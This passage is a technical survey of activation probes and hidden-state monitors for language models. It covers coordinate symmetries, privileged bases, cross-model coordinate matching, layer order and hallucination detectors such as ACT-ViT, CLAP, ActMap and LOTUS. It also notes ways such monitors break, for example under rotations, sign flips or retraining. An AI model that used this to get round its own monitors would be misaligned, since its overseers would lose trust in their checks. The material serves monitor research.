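The L2 penalty depends on the length of $w$, so rotations preserve it but stretching doesn't. The L1 penalty is a sum of absolute values, and among linear changes only signed permutations preserve it for every $w$. In the example, the L1 probe uses only the first coordinate. After the rotation, it uses only the new second coordinate, which is an equal mix of the two old ones, so it is a different classifier.

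LDA is hard to use on real hidden states. The covariance of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,096 examples has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to the estimate, which gives weights proportional to $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. The L2 probe in the example points in exactly this direction. The direction is close to LDA's when $\lambda$ is small and close to the difference in means when $\lambda$ is large, but any positive $\lambda$ removes the equivariance to stretching. Some developers instead divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training an L2 probe. This makes the method equivariant to stretching along the coordinates but no longer to rotation.

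Equivariance to rotation is enough for rotated copies of a model, such as those QuaRot produces, but fine-tuning can change hidden states in other ways. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 of the model's own activations, which makes the probes invariant to affine changes (invertible linear maps plus a shift). They find that these simple changes partly explain why probes sometimes transfer poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version.

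Yao and colleagues list which common quantities survive which changes. The main entries are:

| Changes | Quantities that survive them |
|---|---|
| Any affine change | rank and span of centred hidden states; whether one subspace contains another; canonical correlations between two models |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | angles between directions; leading principal components; nearest neighbours |
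| Rotations, reflections and shifts | distances between hidden states; the size of a vector added to steer a model; reconstruction error |
| Signed permutations | a penalty on the absolute size of each coordinate |

The quantities in each row also stay the same under the changes in the rows below it. Uniform scaling is almost an exact symmetry of an RMSNorm model, so a monitor that reads the residual stream is safer using angles than distances.

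### Which families of probes work in any coordinates

After a change of coordinates, retraining can restore the old scores only if the developer's family of probes includes, for each original probe, one that computes the same scores from the new coordinates. Linear probes with a constant term meet this condition, because replacing $h$ with $Ah+t$ in $w\cdot h+b$ gives another linear function plus a constant. Probes restricted to 10 coordinates do not, because computing the same scores after a rotation usually requires all the coordinates.

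Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider families of continuous functions in which any weighted sum of two probes is also a probe, and in which a finite number of coefficients determines each probe. They prove that if such a family is closed under every affine change, it contains either only the zero function or exactly the polynomials up to some degree $\ell$. Linear probes are the case $\ell=1$.

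The one-coordinate case shows why. If a family closed under shifts contains $f(x)$, it also contains $f(x+t)$ for every $t$, and therefore the derivatives of $f$. Because the family has finitely many coefficients, only finitely many of these derivatives can be independent, so $f$ satisfies a linear differential equation with constant coefficients. The solutions are combinations of polynomials, exponentials and sine waves. Closure under scaling rules out exponentials, because a family that contains $e^x$ must also contain $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, which are all independent. It rules out sine waves for the same reason, so only polynomials remain.

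With several coordinates, the family must include products of different coordinates as well as squares. The 45° rotation from the example turns $x^2-y^2$ into $-2xy$, which a probe that uses only squares cannot compute. Lee and Kondor tested this on synthetic data with 64 coordinates. They applied 20 random affine changes and converted a full quadratic probe to each new set of coordinates algebraically. Its outputs changed by at most about $10^{-11}$. A probe restricted to the 50 products that had mattered most in the original coordinates fell to an average $R^2$ of −18.3, where 0 is the score for always predicting the mean.

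A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates needs about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore use a smaller family, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third:

$$f(h)=\alpha\,(v_1\cdot h+b_1)(v_2\cdot h+b_2)+w\cdot h+c$$

This rank-1 probe has about 12,000 weights and keeps its form under every affine change. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because rank-1 probes aren't closed under addition; the sum of two usually has rank 2. Similarly, a probe with 100 hidden neurons can absorb any affine change in its first layer, but the sum of two such probes can require 200 neurons. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out small neural networks as monitors.

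### The final layer and products of features

Lee and Kondor justify their focus on affine changes with a second theorem, which compares two models just before the matrix that produces the logits. Let $\gamma(x)$ and $\gamma_*(x)$ be the two models' final vectors for input $x$, both with $d$ numbers, and let $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$ be their final matrices. Suppose the logits are equal for every input:

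$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x)=\Lambda\gamma(x)$$

If both matrices have rank $d$ and the vectors $\gamma(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, a unique invertible matrix relates the two sets of vectors. This is because $\Lambda_*$ has a left inverse, and multiplying both sides by it gives $\gamma_*(x)$ as a fixed matrix times $\gamma(x)$. If the final layers have biases, the vectors can also differ by a shift.

This allows stretching as well as rotation, unlike the exact symmetries of the residual stream, because the vectors come after the last normalization. For example, doubling one gain of that normalization and halving the matching column of the final matrix stretches the vectors without changing the logits. However, monitors usually read middle layers, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the symmetries there may not be exactly affine. For a probe at those layers, the theorem is a reason to consider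 affine changes, but it doesn't prove that they are the right ones.

The polynomial theorem also suggests what to try when a linear probe fails, which is to allow products of features. Lee and Kondor hid two features $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional vector. The task, a version of XOR, was to tell whether the features were equal. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, which is guessing, and a quadratic probe reached 1.000. No amount of data would help the linear probe, because any linear score $s$ satisfies

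$$s(1,1)+s(-1,-1)=s(1,-1)+s(-1,1)$$

and so cannot put both equal pairs above both unequal ones. In similar tasks that require degree $N$, for every $N$ from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance and polynomials of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985.

Subject–verb agreement has the same structure, since "dogs bark" and "dog barks" agree in number and "dogs barks" doesn't. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for basic properties of words and applied them to the subject and the verb. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agree:

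| Language model | Linear AUROC | Full quadratic AUROC | Rank-1 quadratic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic classifier can express everything the rank-1 classifier can, but it overfits, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training data. The same pattern of equal and unequal pairs occurs in safety monitoring, when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. To detect such mismatches, Lee and Kondor combined a score for the prompt's risk with a score for refusal. The rank-1 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear classifier.

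### Outliers in particular coordinates

Training does not treat all directions in the residual stream alike, so individual coordinates can have a special role, and a developer who ignores them may lose information. A basis is privileged when its individual coordinates carry meaning, so that a rotation would hide structure. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated reports that a few coordinates in large models have values up to 20 times larger than any others.

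Elhage and colleagues tested whether the basis is arbitrary by measuring the kurtosis of hidden state vectors, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Normally distributed entries have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector of 4,096 entries with a single nonzero one has a kurtosis of about 4,096. In a random basis, each feature spreads over all the coordinates, so the entries should look roughly normal. A kurtosis far above 3 therefore shows that the basis isn't arbitrary, although a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that it is. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in a model with 200 million parameters, and almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same hidden states.

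They then looked for the cause of the outliers, which remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions equally. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which ruled out a dependence on rounding when the model runs. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in when all the blocks shared one rotation, but nearly vanished when each block had its own. A transformer therefore doesn't need a privileged basis, but something in ordinary training creates one.

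Elhage and colleagues suspected that the privileged basis comes from Adam, the standard optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this reduces each gradient to little more than its sign. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step in the direction (1, 0). If the gradient is rotated by 45°, it becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the step becomes (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Like the L1 probe, Adam is therefore not equivariant to rotation. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent removed the privileged basis in a model with 12 million parameters.

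The most extreme outliers are called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) summarizes earlier work that defined them as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They occur mostly at the first token or at punctuation, where they help attention heads assign weight to a token with little content. They change very little from text to text, so they are of little use for detecting harmful text, but they can dominate a comparison between hidden states. For example, two hidden states that share one coordinate of 1,000 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even if the rest of each has length 100 and points in an unrelated direction.

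Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. In three training runs of Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one run; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the run they followed closely, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. A coordinate can therefore have a stable role within one model and its descendants, even though its number doesn't identify a coordinate with the same role in a model trained from another seed.

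### Optimizers that treat directions alike

Recent work has tried to train models without a privileged basis. Muon, an optimizer used for Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, works on whole weight matrices. If a gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, Muon's update is approximately $UV^\top$. Rotating the residual coordinates by $Q$ turns the gradient into $USV^\top Q^\top$ and the update into $UV^\top Q^\top$, so the update rotates along with the weights.

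Muon reduces the outliers but doesn't remove them. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) combines it with two changes to the architecture: an RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, and a learned projection that spreads out large values from the embedding table. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained this way on a trillion tokens had no such outliers. The project's code page, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), reports that in smaller runs of 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon alone. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also concludes that Muon alone isn't enough.

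The remaining outliers are not surprising, because ordinary RMSNorm still has a separate gain for each coordinate. If all coordinates shared a single gain, the gain matrix would commute with every rotation, so every rotation would be an exact symmetry even without absorbing the gain into the weights that follow. Training choices other than the optimizer also matter. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of a massive activation was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay strength. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) varied other training settings and found that the size of massive activations was largely independent of how well the model predicted text. A monitor that relies on these values may therefore fail on a retrained model that is just as capable.

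### When rotation-equivariant training needs more data

Outliers show that some coordinates are special, but not that the signal a monitor needs is confined to a few of them. Whether a rotation-equivariant training method wastes data depends on the latter. In *Feature Selection, L1 vs. L2 Regularization, and Rotational Invariance*, Ng (2004) studies the case in which only a few of $n$ coordinates determine the label. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty then needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For any rotation-equivariant method, Ng constructs a problem in which a single coordinate determines the label but the method needs a number of examples proportional to $n$.

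This is because a rotation-equivariant method does exactly as well on the original problem as on any rotated version of it. It cannot favour coordinate 17 over a direction that mixes all the coordinates, so it has to search among all directions in $n$-dimensional space. Doubling the number of useless coordinates therefore doubles the lower bound for such a method, but adds only a constant to the requirement for the L1 probe. The lower bound applies to difference in means, LDA and L2 probes.

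Ng's result is about the worst case. If the harmful direction is spread over thousands of coordinates, the L1 probe has no such advantage. It also loses the advantage on a rotated copy of the model, where a signal that was in one coordinate is spread over all of them. A developer can check which case applies by training both kinds of probe on small samples of the hidden states and comparing their accuracy on held-out texts. In the H-Neurons experiments, a few MLP neurons were often enough, but this may not carry over to the residual stream, because a nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately and nothing similar acts on the residual stream's coordinates.

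### Rotations between separately trained models

Two models trained from different seeds might have the same features, but with the coordinates renumbered or mixed together. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compares nine training runs of Pythia-70m, whose hidden states have 512 coordinates, and several runs of a tiny model that checks brackets. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and applied it to the others. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features and, like a probe, applies fixed weights to the hidden state. At most layers of Pythia-70m, the explained variance was negative, meaning that the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states less accurately than always predicting their average would.

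McCann then ran both models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a rotation between them by the orthogonal Procrustes method. If $H_0$ and $H_1$ hold the two models' centred hidden states, with one row per token, the method finds

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\lVert H_1O-H_0\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this rotation, the old autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance in Pythia-70m.

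The fitted rotations look random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the $\sqrt{2\times512}=32.00$ expected for a random rotation, and their eigenvalue distribution also matched that of a random rotation. But neither check rules out a renumbering of the coordinates. A random permutation of 512 coordinates leaves one of them in place on average, so its distance from the identity is about $\sqrt{2\times511}=31.97$, and its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The distance to the nearest permutation is more informative. It was 29.6, so the entries of $R$ at the matched positions average about 0.14, whereas a true renumbering would give 1. A few matching outlier coordinates would barely affect that average, so McCann's result is compatible with a privileged basis that involves only a small part of the residual stream.

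It is less clear that a rotation makes the models' features interchangeable. In the bracket model, McCann found that random noise with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states also gave an explained variance of 0.94–0.98. High explained variance after rotation therefore mostly shows that the two models' hidden states vary by similar amounts in corresponding directions. A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both models. On this test, the average correlation in Pythia-70m rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, a large improvement but far from a perfect match. McCann did not test models larger than Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards.

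Coordinates can also drift during a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, the fitted rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations fitted between different runs. This result comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints. McCann calls it "the most dubious part of the experiment" in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work.

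### Matching coordinates and their signs

If two models do differ by a signed permutation, a developer can recover it from unlabelled text. Sweeney runs both models on the same tokens, subtracts each coordinate's average and computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between coordinate $i$ of one model and coordinate $j$ of the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, then finds

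$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_i|C_{i,\pi(i)}|$$

The sign of each matched correlation shows whether that coordinate has flipped.

Older matching methods omit the absolute value and maximize $\sum_iC_{i,\pi(i)}$. This can fail when, for example, a model has four uncorrelated coordinates and a copy flips the signs of the last two. The true partners then have correlations 1, 1, −1 and −1, and all other correlations are 0. The correct pairing totals 0, but swapping the last two partners raises the total to 2, so these methods return the wrong pairing. With absolute values, the correct pairing totals 4 and the wrong one still totals 2.

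The older method scores a perfect negative correlation as the worst possible match, so if at least two coordinates are flipped, it mismatches all of them. When signs are random, half the coordinates flip on average, and accuracy cannot exceed about one half however much text the developer uses. Sweeney proved this for uncorrelated coordinates and confirmed it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after applying a known signed permutation to each. The older method recovered 49.4–49.9% of the pairs, while Sweeney's method recovered all of them and needed only 22 tokens in TinyLlama-1.1B.

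### Descendants and separate pretraining runs

For naturally trained models, no permutation is known in advance, and how closely their coordinates match depends on their ancestry. When Sweeney matched models to fine-tuned or further-trained versions of the same base, almost every coordinate paired with the coordinate of the same number, with no change of sign. The share was 96.2% between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, and 100% between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version. This pattern can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at every coordinate. It matched a sibling model at 91.5% of coordinates, and Qwen2-1.5B, from the previous generation, at 0.2%.

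Rematching the coordinates of such descendants can increase error. Sweeney moved a sparse autoencoder from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version. With the original numbering, the normalized reconstruction error was 0.673. A fitted permutation raised it to 0.817, a fitted signed permutation to 0.942 and a fitted rotation to 1.115. If an engineer renumbers a model's coordinates before fine-tuning, recording the new numbering is better than matching coordinates later. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the recorded map was still correct for every coordinate after 1,500 steps, while matching the final checkpoints of different runs recovered only 60.3% on average. A monitor for one model and its descendants can therefore use the numbering of the residual coordinates, though fine-tuning may still make its scores less accurate.

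Separate pretraining runs give a very different result. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using about 70,000 tokens, and tested how well each predicted one model's hidden states from the other's on new text:

| Type of map | $R^2$ on new text |
|---|---|
| Same numbering | −0.971 |
| Best permutation | −0.742 |
| Best signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Best rotation or reflection | 0.146 |
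| Regularized linear map | 0.467 |

A few coordinates do seem to have counterparts in another model. Sweeney kept only the pairs that matched with the same sign on several kinds of text. This left 28 of 896 coordinates for the 0.5B versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and 10 of 2,048 for two pretraining runs of TinyLlama. Sweeney then changed a coordinate in one Qwen model and its partner in the other, and compared the effects on the logits. For the 10 pairs with opposite signs, the effects had an average correlation of 0.185 when the second change accounted for the sign flip and −0.010 when it didn't. The correlation is weak but suggests the fitted signs are real.

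The two Qwen generations are a harder test than McCann's because they differ in more than their random seed. The best rotation explained only 15% of the variance, while a general linear map explained 47%. Making a monitor ignore rotations would therefore remove only a small part of the difference between these two models. The monitor would also have to handle stretching and the 53% of the variance that no linear map in Sweeney's test could predict.

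## Layer order: what a monitor may ignore about depth

A monitor meant for several language models has to handle different numbers of layers. It can do this by treating the layers as a set, as a set encoder treats neurons, but it may then lose information it needs from their order. Unlike renumbering neurons, reordering layers isn't an exact symmetry.

### Why two layers can't simply change places

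Write $F_a(h)$ for everything that layer $a$ adds to the residual stream when its input is $h$. Running layer $a$ and then layer $b$ gives $h+F_a(h)+F_b(h+F_a(h))$. The result of running them in the opposite order differs from this by

$$\big[F_b(h+F_a(h))-F_b(h)\big]-\big[F_a(h+F_b(h))-F_a(h)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change in one layer's contribution when the other layer runs first. For example, if layer $a$ adds 1 and layer $b$ doubles its input, 3 becomes 8 when $a$ runs first and 7 when $b$ runs first. The order makes no difference if neither layer responds to what the other writes, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

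Residual connections reduce the difference. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so if the additions are small, both brackets tend to be small. Neighbouring layers also share coordinates. The value of coordinate 17 after one layer is its value after the previous layer plus an update, whereas neuron 17 in one MLP block has no special relation to neuron 17 in the next.

Even when exchanging two layers leaves the output unchanged, it doesn't exchange their hidden states. Suppose the stream starts at (0, 0), layer $a$ always adds (1, 0) and layer $b$ always adds (0, 1):

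| Order | After the first layer | After the second layer | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| $b$, then $a$ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

The exchange swaps the two updates, but it replaces one hidden state with a new vector and leaves the other unchanged. A monitor that treats the hidden states as a set would therefore detect the exchange, unlike one that treats the updates as a set.

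### Deleting, swapping and shuffling layers

Several experiments measure how much a model's outputs depend on the order of its layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust.

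Lad and colleagues suggest that a model's layers fall into four stages. Early layers combine information from nearby tokens, and the next layers build features of the task and of the things the text mentions. From about the midpoint, hidden states align more closely with the output vocabulary, and the last layer removes features that add noise to the prediction. If this is right, layers within a stage should be easier to swap than layers from different stages.

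Later results partly fit this picture. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested skipping and repeating every block of consecutive layers in a language model. Accuracy collapsed when the block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers after layer 25 made little difference, and repeating layers 18–22 slightly improved accuracy.

The middle layers tolerate larger changes. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) rearranged many of them at once in Llama-2-7B and BERT, and performance declined gradually as the number of affected layers grew. Shuffling did less harm than reversing, perhaps because a random order keeps, on average, half of all layer pairs in their original order, while a reversal keeps none. The paper also ran the middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs. Scores on most benchmarks again declined gradually,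 but scores on mathematical word problems fell much more, which suggests that tasks with several dependent steps rely more on layer order.

A model can be robust to swapping two layers even when they do different things, because a swap keeps both computations. *No Free Swap* (2026) compared swapping two layers with replacing one by a copy of the other. In every model and pair it tested, the swap changed the outputs no more than the replacement did. The gap was largest in deep, well-trained models with rotary position encoding.

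Layer order matters a great deal in some transformers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered all the layers of models that make predictions from tables of data. Average accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 with shuffled layers and to 0.682 with reversed layers. A measure of how much the layers compress the hidden states also fell on all 60 datasets, from an average of 1.94 to 1.05 after shuffling and 1.01 after reversal.

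These experiments change the model, while a monitor on a frozen model always receives the layers in their original order. The experiments make it plausible that neighbouring middle layers hold similar information, but only the monitor's accuracy can show whether it needs the layer order.

### Five ways to handle depth

A designer can choose how much of the layer order the monitor uses:

| Design | In models with 32 and 64 layers | What the monitor ignores or assumes |
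|---|---|---|
| One chosen layer | layer 20 in both | assumes that a layer number means the same in both models |
| Relative depth | layer 20 and layer 40 | ignores a uniform stretching of depth |
| Pooling within ordered bands | eight bands of 4 or 8 layers | ignores the order within each band |
| Sequence model with depth positions | every layer, labelled with its position | ignores nothing by construction |
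| Full indifference | one average over all layers | ignores every reordering |

A monitor that pools layers within bands ignores far fewer reorderings than one that ignores layer order entirely. With 32 layers, pooling in eight bands of four ignores $(4!)^8$, or about $10^{11}$, orderings, while ignoring layer order entirely covers all $32!$, or about $2.6\times10^{35}$. *LEMON* ignores only cyclic shifts, which move every layer by the same number of places and wrap around at the end.

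None of these assumptions is an exact symmetry. For a frozen model, reordering the layers is extrinsic in Wang and colleagues' sense, so ignoring layer order doesn't necessarily force the monitor to make errors, but it may make the monitor's task harder.

### ACT-ViT

The best layer to probe varies between models, which is a reason not to rely on one chosen layer. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes to detect wrong answers from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a separate probe at every layer for each of the first three and last three tokens of a response. On questions about films, the best layers were near the middle in Mistral and Llama but near the end in Qwen. The best tokens were near the start of the response in Mistral and near the end in the other two models. Mistral's best position was layer 14 at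 the first token. A probe at this position in Llama or Qwen had an AUROC about 0.07 below the best probe for that model.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore built a monitor, ACT-ViT, that reads every layer and token of the response. It works in four steps:

1. ACT-ViT collects the hidden states in one table, the activation tensor. With 50 layers, 512 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the tensor takes about 0.2 gigabytes.
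2. It divides the layers into eight consecutive bands and keeps the largest value of each coordinate in each band. In the main experiments, it keeps 100 token positions.
3. A linear adapter multiplies each pooled vector by a matrix that converts it to a size shared by all models. Each language model has its own matrix, which is the same for all bands and tokens.
4. A vision transformer, a network designed for images, divides the pooled table into small patches. It adds learned codes for their positions, compares the patches by attention and produces a score.

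ACT-ViT thus ignores the order of layers within a band but uses the order of the bands. The code pads Qwen's 28 layers to 32, so each band spans four layers in all three models and the bands don't correspond exactly to relative depth.

One adapter can serve all layers because they share the coordinates of the residual stream. But max pooling before the adapter limits which changes of coordinates the adapter can undo. It can undo a reordering, which only reorders the maxima, but not always a sign flip. If a coordinate takes the values 1, 5, −3 and 2 in a band, its maximum is 5. After a sign flip, the values are −1, −5, 3 and −2 and the maximum is 3, from which no adapter can recover the 5. Averaging would avoid this problem because the average only changes sign. In models with RMSNorm, such flips can be made without changing the outputs, so two copies of a model with identical outputs can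 give ACT-ViT different information.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on 15 combinations of the three models with five datasets, which cover trivia, questions that require several facts (with and without supporting text), film roles and the sentiment of film reviews. Averaging their results over the datasets gives these AUROCs:

| Monitor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
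| Probe at the best layer and token on validation data | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| MLP on the flattened pooled table, trained on all 15 combinations | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.838 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on one combination at a time | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 combinations | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| ACT-ViT, with a frozen transformer and a new adapter | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.894 |

The jointly trained ACT-ViT beat every earlier probe and probability statistic in 14 of the 15 combinations, by up to 0.07. The exception was film reviews with Mistral, where it was 0.006 behind.

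For the last row of the table, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two of the language models, froze the vision transformer and trained only a new adapter for the third. This version beat the earlier methods in 13 of 15 combinations and did about as well as an ACT-ViT trained entirely on the third model. The new adapter still needs labelled examples from that model, so this isn't zero-shot transfer, but the adapter may need fewer examples. In a test with a new dataset, ACT-ViT adapted to Mistral with 1,000 examples did better than a probe trained on 10,000, although its vision transformer had already been trained on Mistral's answers to other datasets.

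These results support reading many layers, but they don't isolate the value of layer order. The flattened MLP also has separate weights for each band, and it still did worse than a single probe. Fine detail about depth seems to matter little, since ACT-ViT with only four bands and 20 token positions reached about 0.86 with Qwen on questions that require several facts, compared with 0.81 for the selected probe.

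### Layers as a sequence or as a set

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. Its monitor, CLAP, reads the last token's hidden state at every layer, reduces each state to 128 numbers, and passes them in layer order to a small transformer. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so layer order matters only if the transformer also receives each layer's position. The description of CLAP doesn't include this detail.

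Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with two simpler monitors on Llama-7B. One takes the maximum of each coordinate over all layers, which discards the order. The other shortens the hidden states and joins them end to end, so that its linear classifier has separate weights for each layer. The last column shows AUROC when the monitors trained on TriviaQA but had to detect wrong answers about which country a city is in:

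| Monitor | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over all layers | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.509 |
| Layers joined in order | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 |
| CLAP | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 |

Taking the maximum over all layers lowered the score by about 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on Natural Questions. Some of this difference may come from size, because the maximum-based monitor has about 4,000 weights and the joined version has 528,000. On the city questions, all three monitors performed close to chance.

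Reading all layers was also only modestly better than reading one well-chosen layer. Over 20 pairs of training and test topics, CLAP's average AUROC was 1.3–3.6% higher than that of the layer that did best in validation in four language models, and 1.6% lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five monitors on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about short passages. Another language model labelled the answers that the passage did not support. On 5,000 held-out answers, a monitor that averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.744. One that averaged over tokens only, applied a small network to each layer and added up the results reached 0.807. Two transformers that process the layers as a sequence reached 0.849 and 0.858.

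The paper's formula for the second monitor uses the same network for every layer, so the sum does not depend on layer order. If the code does the same, the gain from 0.744 to 0.807 came from processing each layer before pooling, as a set encoder does, and required no information about order. The transformers also read individual tokens, so layer order may explain only part of their further gain.

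### ActMap and LOTUS

Two monitors from late 2026 keep the layer order but compress the hidden states much more than ACT-ViT does. *ActMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) summarizes each coordinate's values over the response with 12 statistics, such as the average over each quarter of the response and the value at the last token. It averages neighbouring coordinates to get 128 numbers per layer, and neighbouring layers to get 32 rows. In a 64-layer model, each row averages two layers, so the rows represent relative depth. The resulting ActMap is 67 times smaller than ACT-ViT's input.

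Dardini and Calegari tested both monitors on four datasets and three language models. The data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and no source question or article appeared in both the training and test sets. ActMap averaged 0.825 and ACT-ViT 0.823. ActMap scored higher in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and its probabilities were better calibrated (closer to the true error rates) in ten.

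ActMap did not transfer to new models without retraining. A classifier trained on two language models and tested on the third had an average AUROC of 0.510. Transfer between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave an AUROC of about 0.52 in either direction, although a classifier trained on the 32B model's own answers averaged 0.868. Matching relative depth is therefore not enough for transfer. The two Qwen models also have different residual coordinates, and ActMap has no adapter to relate them.

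Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, introduced LOTUS, which reads layers 15–23, counting from zero. For each layer, it computes the maximum of each coordinate over the response, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. This gives three tables $X$ of layers by coordinates, which LOTUS compresses using

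$$G=U_L^\top X\,U_F$$

The columns of $U_L$ are weighted combinations of layers, and those of $U_F$ of coordinates. LOTUS fits both without labels, to preserve as much variation as possible. This leaves 896 numbers for a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Because $U_L$ can weight each layer differently, LOTUS can use layer order.

Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and kept all answers to a training question out of the test set. With this question-level split, LOTUS had a higher AUROC than ACT-ViT in six of eight cases:

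| Dataset | LOTUS, Qwen2.5-7B | ACT-ViT, Qwen2.5-7B | LOTUS, Llama-3.1-8B | ACT-ViT, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.854 | 0.830 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.847 | 0.878 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.879 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.794 |

The average advantage was 0.011, and two of the six wins were by 0.002 or less. ACT-ViT did better on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset.

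When the answers were split at random instead, about 94% of questions had answers in both the training and test sets, and LOTUS led in seven of eight cases, by 0.046 on average. A monitor can do well on such a split by recognizing questions that the language model tends to get wrong, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. LOTUS gained more from the overlap than ACT-ViT did, so the question-level result is the fairer comparison.

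### Signals at particular depths

Useful information about factual errors is spread over many layers but is stronger in some than in others. Sharma and colleagues trained monitors on single layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using the maximum of each coordinate. On TyDiQA-GP, AUROC rose from 0.765 at the embedding to 0.882 at layer 17, then fell to 0.833 at the last layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, versions of LOTUS that read earlier layers did better, scoring 0.916 on TruthfulQA with layers 3–11, 0.894 with layers 15–23 and 0.878 with layers 23–31. A window of layers that suits one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

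The order of the middle layers matters little for this task. Sharma and colleagues replaced LOTUS's weighted combinations with a plain average over the nine layers, which ignores their order. In four tests, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.016 to +0.001. One weighted combination of layers per table did almost as well as the usual four or five.

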